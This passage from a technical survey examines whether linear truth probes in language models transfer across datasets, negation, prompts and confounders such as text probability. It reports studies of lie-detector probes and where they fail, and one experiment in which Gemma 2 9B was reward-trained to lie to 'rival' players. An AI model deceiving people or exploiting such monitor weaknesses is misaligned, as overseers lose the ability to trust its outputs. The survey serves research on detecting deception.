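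The last two columns give the average AUROC on those three datasets. For joint training, the probe was trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth that was held out.

| Model | TruthfulQA itself | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
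| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Part of the failure comes from the probe rather than the model. On Qwen2 7B, a probe that used all 3,584 dimensions scored near chance on SciQ (0.50) and CommonsenseQA (0.47), and 0.69 on FEVER. The five-dimensional probe scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79 on the same activations.

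The GPT-2 results provide little evidence about shared directions on two of the three datasets, SciQ and CommonsenseQA. With the smallest GPT-2, even a probe trained on the target data reached only about 0.55 to 0.63 on these datasets, so there was very little signal for a transferred probe to detect.

HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, gave the most extreme result. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while refitted probes reached 0.98 to 0.99. Cho and colleagues report an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the two directions and call them essentially orthogonal.

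Orthogonal coding directions, however, would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.18 after transfer and 0.99 after refitting, which implies a cosine of about −0.4 between the directions if the noise is equal in all directions. So at least in this model, the TruthfulQA probe seems to pick up something that reverses on HaluEval and may have little to do with truth. Even the smallest GPT-2 reached 0.98 on HaluEval after refitting, so right and wrong answers there probably differ in some easily detected way.

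### Why training on several datasets helps

Cho and colleagues conclude that joint training corrects a mismatch of directions. We can estimate how much it should help if each task's coding direction is a shared part plus a task-specific part, and the specific parts are unrelated to one another. Training on *K* tasks averages the specific parts, which shrinks them relative to the shared one. If the directions have equal lengths, the cosine between the averaged direction and that of a new task is

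PS / √(PS + (1 − PS)/*K*)

With a PS of 0.2 between tasks, the cosine between the probe and the new task's direction rises from 0.20 for one training task to 0.29 for three, 0.35 for six and 0.43 for forty. It cannot exceed √PS, which is 0.45 here. If a probe trained on the new task would reach an AUROC of 0.95 and the noise is equal in all directions, the four cosines correspond to AUROCs of 0.63, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.76. Adding tasks helps, but a probe can still fall well short of one trained on the target task, even when a shared direction exists. This fits what Azizian and colleagues found with six tasks.

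The gains in the table above are too large for this explanation. For Qwen2 1.5B, averaging over three unrelated datasets should raise the score from 0.53 to only about 0.55, but it rose to 0.85. (A separate analysis in the same paper gives this model a higher starting score, averaging 0.65. The predicted score would then be about 0.69, which is still too low.)

A more likely explanation is that TruthfulQA is unusual and the other three datasets resemble one another. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether each answer was correct, the probability it gave to "Yes" separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on the other three datasets, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A direction that tracks whether the model believes an answer would therefore transfer among those three datasets and fail on TruthfulQA. Training on CommonsenseQA alone and testing on SciQ would show whether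 the number of training datasets matters or only their similarity to the target.

Marks and Tegmark's results also suggest that the choice of training data matters. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones improved transfer to other topics, even though both sets are about numbers. A larger first number makes a statement more likely to be true in one set and less likely in the other, so a probe trained on both can't use that number's size to predict truth. Two conditions that differ in this way can prevent a probe from using a misleading feature, while many similar conditions would not.

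### Which differences explain the disagreement

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, count a probe as generalizing if its AUROC is above 0.5. Azizian and colleagues compare its AUROC with that of a probe trained on the target task. If the target-task probe reaches 0.9, a transferred probe that reaches 0.7 succeeds by the first standard but fails by the second.

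Bao and colleagues trained probes on factual statements from six topics and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to TriviaQA questions, about 55% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. What the probe learned from the given statements partly carried over to the model's own answers, but it would be a poor filter at that threshold.

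On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the statement probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Training a probe on the target task therefore does not always give the best performance.

A model's own wrong answer also differs from a false statement supplied by a researcher. Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth the models had very likely learned, and they explicitly exclude question answering from their definition of truth. A model that answers wrongly often hasn't learned the fact or has made a calculation error. A probe for such errors may detect signs of difficulty, which could easily differ between trivia and arithmetic. The TriviaQA result shows that probes can still transfer from statements to the model's own answers. But none of these studies presents the same questions in both forms, so we don't know how much the change of form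 affects transfer.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the task within a single model, which helps to rule out other explanations. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models that Azizian and colleagues used. A probe trained on one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, whereas Azizian and colleagues found that mathematics probes largely failed to transfer to other tasks. Both groups took activations about three quarters of the way through the model, so neither the model nor the layer is likely to explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the use of the model's own answers, the format, and the longer calculations in some of the mathematics questions.

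The amount of computation needed to check a statement affects transfer even when the topic stays the same. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country, which a model can check by comparing two facts. The probe's AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, where the model has to count, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Transfer from one-step to two-step equations was also poor. The harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute to the drop. Still, moving from arithmetic to geography reduced performance less than moving from a short list of cities to a longer one.

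Their experiments with instructions show again that cosine similarity between probes can be misleading. Probes trained on simple city statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" were almost orthogonal to probes trained without the instruction. But when the instruction was added, probes trained without it on plain or negated city statements lost much of their AUROC only in certain layers. The instruction also improved transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-step equations generalized weakly to the simpler city statements without it, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 across the instructed prompts.

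The effect of model size is harder to separate from the other differences. Marks and Tegmark held the data fixed and found better transfer in larger models, but only within one family. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, every model below one billion parameters was a base model and every larger one had been tuned to follow instructions, so either property could explain why joint training helped only the larger models. The seven tasks that Azizian and colleagues used have not been tested across model sizes in the same way. None of these transfer experiments includes a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

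## Truth probes tested on negated statements

Negating a statement keeps its topic and nearly all its words, which avoids many of the differences that make transfer between tasks hard to interpret. Combining truth with polarity also gives the same four conditions as the constructed example. Training a probe on affirmative statements and testing it on negated ones is one matched split, and the parallelism score for truth compares only two coding directions, one for each polarity.

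### Probes that score below chance

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a type of truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced earlier that year. They trained each probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, using activations from the late layers of the 60-layer LLaMA 30B. They then negated statements from two topics missing from the training data, for example turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

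| Layer | Science facts | Negated science facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.742 | 0.431 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.766 | 0.460 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.722 | 0.555 |

They conclude that the probes probably learned something that matches truth only in the training data, and they list "true and contains no negation" as one candidate. But a probe for that property would reject every negated statement and have an accuracy of about 0.5, since about half of these statements are true. An accuracy of 0.373 means that the probe accepted false negated statements more often than true ones, so at least part of the signal it used was inversely related to truth on these statements.

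Adding negated statements to the training data helped only a little. Accuracy rose to between 0.526 and 0.601 on the negated science facts, and to between 0.567 and 0.629 on the negated statements about companies. Two features of the training data may explain this. For the science test, it contained 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones. It also contained the affirmative version of every test statement, which may have made the test harder. A probe that has memorized "The earth orbits the sun" as true will tend to classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true as well, because the two sentences share most of their content.

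Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. In the constructed example's notation, negating a statement flips both *s* and *c*, so a probe that detects polarity meets this requirement as well as one that detects truth. To prevent that, the method subtracts from each activation the average for its polarity, then rescales the result. In two of the three layers the probes learned to detect negation anyway, and accuracy never exceeded 57%. The subtraction removes the difference in means that a linear probe would use, but the probes here were small neural networks, which can use other differences between the two sets of activations.

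### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

**m** + *s*·**g** + *s*·*c*·**p**

where **m** is the mean activation of the dataset the statement comes from. The general truth direction **g** points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive truth direction **p** does the same among affirmative statements but is reversed among negated ones. (They write these as t_G and t_P.)

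This is the same formula as in the constructed example, with different symbols. Each dataset contains only one polarity, so **m** includes the separate effect of polarity, which the example wrote as **v**. The general direction is **u**, and the polarity-sensitive direction is the interaction component **w**.

The data covered six topics: city locations, Spanish word meanings, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had between 164 and 1,496 statements, plus a negated copy of each. Most of the results come from layer 12 of LLaMA 3 8B. Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions, **g** and **p**, by least squares on five topics and tested them on the sixth. On the held-out topic, **g** separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC for **p** was close to 1 on affirmative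 statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

To look for further directions, the researchers averaged the true and the false activations in each dataset, subtracted the dataset's mean, and ran principal component analysis on the averages. Two components explained more than 60% of the variance and nearly coincided with **g** and **p**. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component. Much of the remaining variance is probably specific to single topics. After they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics.

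Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this analysis. It projects an activation onto **g** and onto a separate polarity direction, so it can set a different threshold for negated statements. Its average accuracy on held-out topics was 93.9%, against 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced mixture, so for new topics the balanced training data matters more than explicitly separating the two directions. Most of the errors on cities came from a poorly placed threshold. All of the roughly 200 misclassified statements were false statements that the classifier labeled true, even though the AUROC for cities was 1.0.

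In tests on lies told in role-play, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, the classifier labelled 93.8% of 104 clear-cut replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But a later paper that Bürger co-wrote, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the eight earlier probes it tested did not reliably flag falsehoods from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

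### From two directions to a parallelism score

The step from false to true is 2(**g** + **p**) for affirmative statements and 2(**g** − **p**) for negated ones. If the two directions are at right angles and have lengths *g* and *p*, the ratio *r* in the earlier identity for PS is *p*²/*g*², so the parallelism score for truth across polarity is

PS = (*g*² − *p*²) / (*g*² + *p*²)

With *g* = 2 and *p* = 1, this is 3/5, the value in the constructed example. With *g* = 1 and *p* = 2, it is −3/5. The noise is 1 and the step length is the same in every row of the table, so a probe trained on affirmative statements classifies new affirmative statements equally well in each row.

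| *g* | *p* | PS | Accuracy on affirmative | Accuracy on negated | AUROC on negated | Accuracy if trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.987 | 0.910 | 0.97 | 0.977 |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.987 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.987 | 0.090 | 0.03 | 0.841 |

In the last row, the probe is wrong about 91% of the negated statements, and a better threshold wouldn't help because the direction is reversed. A probe trained on both polarities still reaches 0.841 because **g** is still present. A general truth direction can therefore exist in activations where a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails systematically, so the findings of Levinstein and Herrmann and of Bürger and colleagues don't contradict each other.

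The sign of PS depends only on which of the two directions is longer. If the directions are not at right angles, the denominator is smaller and PS is further from zero.

The name "polarity-sensitive" can mislead, because **p** doesn't tell affirmative statements from negated ones. A probe that read only polarity would give all negated statements about the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. What **p** reads is the product *s*·*c*, the truth of the statement with any "not" removed. An inverted probe responds to whether Paris and France belong together and ignores the "not" between them. (A probe that merely detected how often the two words occur together would behave the same way.)

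### Inversion in the early layers

The balance between the two directions changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and they generalized well in the middle layers. A researcher who chose a layer by its accuracy on affirmative statements could therefore have picked layer 5 or layer 20, and would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model's truth probes generalize to negation.

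They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. If the directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to *g*² and *p*², so a PS can be calculated from them. At layer 7, **p** explained about 0.38 of the variance and **g** about 0.1, which makes **p** nearly twice as long as **g** and gives a PS of about −0.58. At layer 12, the shares were both about 0.33, giving a PS near zero. By layer 16, **g** explained more than **p**, and **p** was shrinking. These values describe only the part of the truth representation that topics share. At layer 7, about half of the truth-related variance lay along neither direction, so the PS for a single topic could be quite different.

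Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transition inside the model, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. Bürger and colleagues' selection method may explain why they picked layer 12, which falls in this transition. They chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart within each dataset, relative to the spread. That separation grows with *g*² + *p*², so the criterion favours layers where both directions are strong, regardless of which is longer.

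The early layers seem to represent whether the claim is true without its "not", and later layers seem to combine this with the negation. This account fits the numbers better than Poulis and colleagues' description of the early probes as capturing mainly sentence polarity, since polarity alone would give an AUROC of 0.5. The information needed to combine the two is available by the middle of the network. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes in the middle layers of several models predicted polarity perfectly. The combined result may still not reach the output. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models were nearly perfect on affirmative prompts and all did significantly worse on negated ones, although negation did shift their answer probabilities in a consistent direction.

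A score below 0.5 counts as inversion only if arbitrary directions rarely score as low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) applied a probe to a new kind of text and found AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 in two layers. Arbitrary directions gave values just as far from 0.5, whether above or below it, because the two classes of text differed so much that almost any direction separated them. This problem is less likely in negation datasets whose true and false sentences follow the same template.

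### Other sentence forms, tasks and instructions

The depth at which probes can read truth depends on what the model has to work out. In the same Llama model, probes were nearly perfect by the early to middle layers on statements joining two city facts with "and", as they were on single facts. Probes on arithmetic and on statements that required counting the cities in a list peaked much later. For the counting statements, AUROC dropped once the list had three cities, and longer lists reduced it very little further, which suggests that the difficulty comes from counting rather than sentence length.

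Poulis and colleagues also investigated why asking "Is the following correct?" changes the truth direction. Their prompt put this question before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Differently worded questions gave probes that pointed in similar directions. When they removed "Answer:", the direction was again close to the one for the bare statement. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with an irrelevant sentence, the direction changed somewhat, but transfer between tasks did not improve. The effect therefore seems to require both a request to judge the statement and a position where the answer comes next. At that position, a probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

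Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe, three linear and one a neural network, on affirmative and negated statements together, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". For Llama 3.1 8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic, though the probes did noticeably worse on "or" than on "and" for three of the six topics. Because the training data included both polarities, these probes could already have learned **g**. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data improved results on "and" and "or" statements.

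Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved the same probes' results on the question-answering tasks described earlier. On multiple-choice questions, two correct and three incorrect examples worked almost as well as five correct ones. The probes' outputs therefore depended mainly on the final answer, and the errors before it had little effect. The probes also generalized to questions about a supplied passage and to summaries of news articles. The summary result is harder to interpret because the true and false summaries came from different datasets and may have differed in style.

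### Does the model or the probe decide?

Bao and colleagues argue that probes fail on negated statements because weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, not because of the probing method, which Levinstein and Herrmann blamed. They trained their four probes on each topic's affirmative statements, tested them on the negated versions, and counted the topics with an AUROC above 0.5.

| Model | Topics that generalized, out of six |
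|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

From the chat version of Llama 2 13B upwards, the four probes barely differed. They also found no truth direction in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, where they scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. These results are good evidence that the choice of classifier matters little. They are weaker evidence that less capable models lack a consistent direction, for three reasons.

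First, the study used one layer per model, between about a third and two fifths of the way through the network. At that depth in Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are about equally long and PS is close to zero. Small differences between topics then determine whether each one falls above or below 0.5, so a count of four out of six is unsurprising. A weaker model might make the transition at a later layer. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer and found strong transfer between plain and negated statements even in Gemma 2 2B, which is much smaller than Llama 2 7B but also newer.

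The second problem is that the training and test facts overlap, which can push scores below 0.5. Suppose all the noise in the constructed example comes from content that negation leaves unchanged, and a difference-of-means probe is trained on 186 affirmative statements, the number in the chemistry dataset. If the noise fills 4,096 dimensions, the probe gets almost every negated version wrong, although the true PS is 0.6. If the noise fills 100 dimensions, its accuracy is 0.85, compared with 0.90 on negated statements about new facts. The bias is worst when the truth signal is weak, so it could produce some of the apparent improvement with capability. Testing on negated statements about facts left out of training would remove this bias.

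If a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, that doesn't show that the model lacks **g**. Bürger and colleagues found both directions in LLaMA 3 8B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

Bao and colleagues left Bürger's classifier out of their main comparison partly because they expect the affirmative and general directions to align in capable models. When **g** and **p** are at right angles, the cosine between those two directions is √((1 + PS)/2), which is 0.71 when PS is zero. The two directions can therefore look fairly similar even when transfer to negated statements is at chance.

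### Measuring the ratio directly

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reports that the cosine between the affirmative and negated coding directions, which is the PS, was −0.415 in layer 14 of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated statements, where the general direction reached 0.954. The train/test split kept all versions of a fact together, so memorized facts can't explain the inversion.

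Inverting the formula for PS gives the relative length of the two directions in each case.

| Model and layer | *p* / *g* | PS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 7 | 1.9 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, layer 14 | 1.6 | −0.42 |

A probe trained on affirmative statements "fails to generalize" in all three rows, but it should score at chance in the middle row and well below chance in the other two. The Qwen model is still inverted halfway through its 28 layers, whereas the Llama model had made the transition by that depth. This supports Bao and colleagues' view that the model matters, but the difference here could be the depth at which the transition happens.

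The principal components provide an independent check on which direction is longer. Vicidomini took the differences between true and false versions of statements in both polarities and found that their first principal component had a cosine of 0.959 with **p** and 0.157 with **g**. In LLaMA 3 8B, Bürger and colleagues had found that the first component corresponded to **g** and the second to **p**. The first component has the most variance, so we would expect these results if **p** is longer than **g** in the Qwen model and **g** is at least as long as **p** in the Llama model.

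The PS doesn't fully account for the size of the inversion. With equal noise in every direction and equal step lengths, an AUROC of 0.981 and a PS of −0.415 would give an AUROC of about 0.2 on negated statements, rather than the observed 0.079. The step from false to true may be longer for negated statements, or the noise may be uneven. Sampling error could also have pulled the measured PS towards zero.

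Most studies report only how well **g** works, which leaves the ratio unknown. In *Social Priors* (2026), for example, a general direction fitted to Qwen3 32B separated true from false perfectly within each polarity. If the noise was small enough, this could happen with a PS of either 0.6 or −0.6. Publishing the lengths of both directions at every layer would show the layer at which a probe trained only on affirmative statements starts to work on negated ones.

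## Other explanations for high or low transfer

The two-direction account predicts which probes will invert on negated statements, but it doesn't identify what the second direction encodes. That direction could encode whether the claim would be true without its "not", how probable the text is, or something about the words themselves. Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because a probe can transfer by tracking any property that correlates with the label in both conditions.

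### What the words alone predict

Garg checks the effect of wording with a *transfer floor*, the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the short sequences of words and characters (*n*-grams) in each statement, not the activations. The classifier trains on the same source dataset as the probe and then labels the target dataset without retraining. Computing the floor requires only the statements and their labels, not a language model.

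The table compares these floors with the accuracy of the difference-of-means probes that Marks and Tegmark published for LLaMA-2. Chance is 0.5 in every row.

| Training data | Test data | Floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
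| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The floor is 0.00 because the number words nearly determine the label. A phrase such as "than ninety" occurs mostly in false "larger than" statements and in true "smaller than" statements. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements therefore gets "smaller than" statements wrong, although it scores 0.99 on new "larger than" statements.

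The 0.35 comes from overlapping facts, as in the negation tests. The classifier had memorized some city-country pairs, and their labels flip in the negated dataset. A linear classifier stayed at 0.47. Garg chose between the classifiers by testing them on unseen pairs. Neither had learned anything useful for those pairs, so the floor could almost as easily have been 0.47.

When the floor is far below chance, a very low score is weaker evidence that a probe's truth direction is inverted. A probe that relied only on the number words would also score far below chance, so the 13B model's score of 0.07 doesn't show that its truth direction points backwards. Successful transfer is more impressive when the floor is this low, because something else in the activations must have outweighed the misleading cues. The 13B probe's 0.75 on negated cities is an example, if memorized pairs were also lowering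 its score.

The distance from such a floor still doesn't measure success, since random guessing would score 50 points above a floor of 0.00. The 70B probe's 0.55 on "smaller than" is barely better than guessing. The probe was trained only on "larger than", so it probably mixes the common direction in Marks and Tegmark's plots with the size of the first number, whose relation to truth reverses for "smaller than".

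When the floor is at chance or above, Garg also uses a ceiling based on the full input, as in the experiment with simulated studies, and reports

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For tasks with a known data-generating process, Garg computes the ceiling exactly by numerical integration. For other tasks, Garg estimates it by fitting the same kinds of classifier to the full input. This estimate is usually too low, which makes the probe look better than it is. Neither method works for truth, because the training statements don't contain the knowledge needed to judge a statement about a new city. Garg therefore sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive result. For transfer from numbers to Spanish words, the probe recovers (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94% of the available range.

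However, that floor of 0.49 is easy to beat. Number comparisons and Spanish translations share almost no content words, so little of what an *n*-gram classifier learns from one applies to the other. The averaged-embedding baseline would be a harder test, because embeddings place related words close together.

A classifier that uses only wording can transfer well when the two conditions share vocabulary. Garg trained *n*-gram classifiers to guess a user's attributes from conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy was 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age group and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. A probe that scored 0.9 on the same transfer would add little to what wording alone predicts.

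*n*-grams also explain some of the transfer of safety probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe requests, and tested them on another benchmark, OR-Bench. The probes of four model families had AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.840, which is 0.03 to 0.20 higher than the 0.640 of a classifier that used only the text.

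### Properties that vary with the label

A *confounder* is a property that varies together with the label, so a probe can use it instead. When the label is truth, the probability of the text is an obvious candidate. Marks and Tegmark correlated the truth of each statement with the log probability that LLaMA-2 70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the statement false.

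They also trained probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. These probes labelled the Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated. So a probe that detects only probability would seem to be a truth probe that transfers from cities to Spanish words, and it would invert on negated statements, as a probe along **p** does. PS wouldn't distinguish probability from truth either, because if a model encoded only probability, the coding directions for "truth" could still be parallel across affirmative topics.

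*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists style, topic and how often facts occur in the training text as other confounders. Sentiment would also be a confounder if the true statements on every topic had a more positive tone than the false ones.

*Counterbalancing* removes such a correlation by making the confounder equally common among true and false statements. Adding negated statements roughly does this for text probability. The table shows the effect on a difference-of-means probe, assuming that the model encodes truth and probability in perpendicular directions, with steps of length 4 along each and noise of 1. Each column is for a different training set, divided equally among the kinds of statement it includes.

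| Test statements | All four kinds in training | False, probable kind missing | Only affirmative kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, probable: "Paris is in France" | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| True, improbable: "Paris is not in Germany" | 0.977 | 0.910 | 0.500 |
| False, probable: "Paris is not in France" | 0.977 | 0.673 | 0.500 |
| False, improbable: "Paris is in Germany" | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| *Correlation of truth and probability in training* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

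When one kind of statement is left out of training, the remaining true statements are more probable on average than the false ones, so the probe gives some weight to probability and gets a third of the missing kind wrong. Ordinary validation wouldn't reveal this, because the probe scores at least 0.91 on every kind it trained on. If the model encoded probability twice as strongly as truth, a probe trained only on affirmative statements would get more than 99% of the negated ones wrong.

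The test data matter as much as the training data. If two topics contain only affirmative statements, transfer between them is 0.998 in this example, and the score doesn't show which property the probe uses.

A truth probe can also detect the answer a task calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an "ally" but give the opposite to a "rival". In ally prompts, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a truth probe trained on them is identical to an expected-answer probe. In rival prompts, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1.

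Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival prompts. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the mix of prompts may not explain the whole gain. The true bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which copying from the prompt can't explain.

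The output token is another confounder, because a model that answers "1" when the bit is 1 may encode only its next word. To avoid this, Jayabahu chose new letters to represent 0 and 1 on every trial.

Counterbalancing a dataset for one property does not control for others. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. The probe had an AUROC of 0.982 on a test where the false answers were more probable than the true ones. Its AUROC was 0.070 on another test, where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, one prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

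They built a better probe by adding training questions for which obeying the system prompt meant giving a false answer. It scored 1.000 on both tests and on a third about a character's beliefs. They designed its training data with these confounders in mind, so its success doesn't rule out other confounders. In Gemma 4 31B, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 when it had to pick out true answers attributed to characters who would deny them.

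Probes trained on a model's own answers may track the model's opinion of those answers rather than their correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which the model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Directions derived from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. The same pattern appeared on MMLU and TruthfulQA, even though nothing was fitted on those datasets. This suggests that some of the transfer between question-answering tasks described earlier reflects what the model believes, whether or not it is correct.

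Some potential confounders have little effect on transfer. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes for grammaticality on sentences with plausible meanings and compared the probes' accuracy on plausible and implausible test sentences. The average difference was 1.06 percentage points, and no model's difference exceeded 4.34 points.

### Choices in the analysis

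Even with well-balanced data, analysis choices can change the score. In the table, "measured" means that researchers compared results with and without the choice, and "reasoned" means that the effect follows from the geometry.

| Choice | CCGP | PS | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the layer with the best test score | Up | Up | Measured for probe accuracy in models of brain recordings, otherwise reasoned |
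| Joining several layers into one vector | Up or down | Up or down | Reasoned |
| Scaling every activation to length 1 | Up or down | Up or down | Reasoned |
| Fitting principal components on all conditions | Usually up | Usually up | Reasoned |
| Picking components by their test score | Up | Up | Large effect of component choice measured for transfer AUROC, otherwise reasoned |

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a layer on the test data inflates scores in models trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the output only because the researchers had picked it on the test data.

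The choice of layer could have a much larger effect on truth probes. When Poulis and colleagues tested such probes on negated statements, the probes mostly confused true with false in the early layers but were accurate by the middle layers.

Choosing the layer on the training conditions avoids this bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. But this method can pick a layer where the probe transfers badly. A similar rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 for two of von Klinski and colleagues' probes, so they chose the layers for these probes on a separate role-play dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36. Choosing the layer on a third condition, used for neither training nor testing, is a good general solution.

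Related prompts on both sides of a split can also distort the choice of layer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when a random split separated nearly identical prompts with opposite labels, and 0.56 when the split kept each pair together.

If a researcher joins several layers into one vector, as Zeng and Wang did, layers with long coding directions dominate PS. Suppose PS is −0.6 in an early layer and 0.6 in a late layer whose coding directions are three times as long. The joined vector has a PS of 0.48, which hides the inversion. Combining layers can also improve transfer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a probe with access to all layers detected hallucinations in unfamiliar domains better than single-layer probes. A score computed from combined layers describes the network as a whole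 and can't show that any single layer has an abstract code.

Scaling activations to length 1 removes most of each coding direction's component toward or away from the origin. Suppose one topic is centred at (10, 0, 0) and another at (0, 10, 0), and the step from false to true is (1, 1, 0) in both. After scaling, the step lies almost entirely along the y-axis in the first topic and the x-axis in the second, so PS drops from 1 to nearly 0. If the steps are (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) instead, scaling raises PS from 0.1 to nearly 1.

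Principal components fitted to data that includes the test conditions can leak information about them, even without labels. In the constructed example, components fitted only to affirmative statements preserve the whole step from false to true, including the interaction, and the probe's accuracy on negated statements is 0.910. Keeping the top two components fitted to all four conditions, which made PS equal to 1, raises this accuracy to 0.977.

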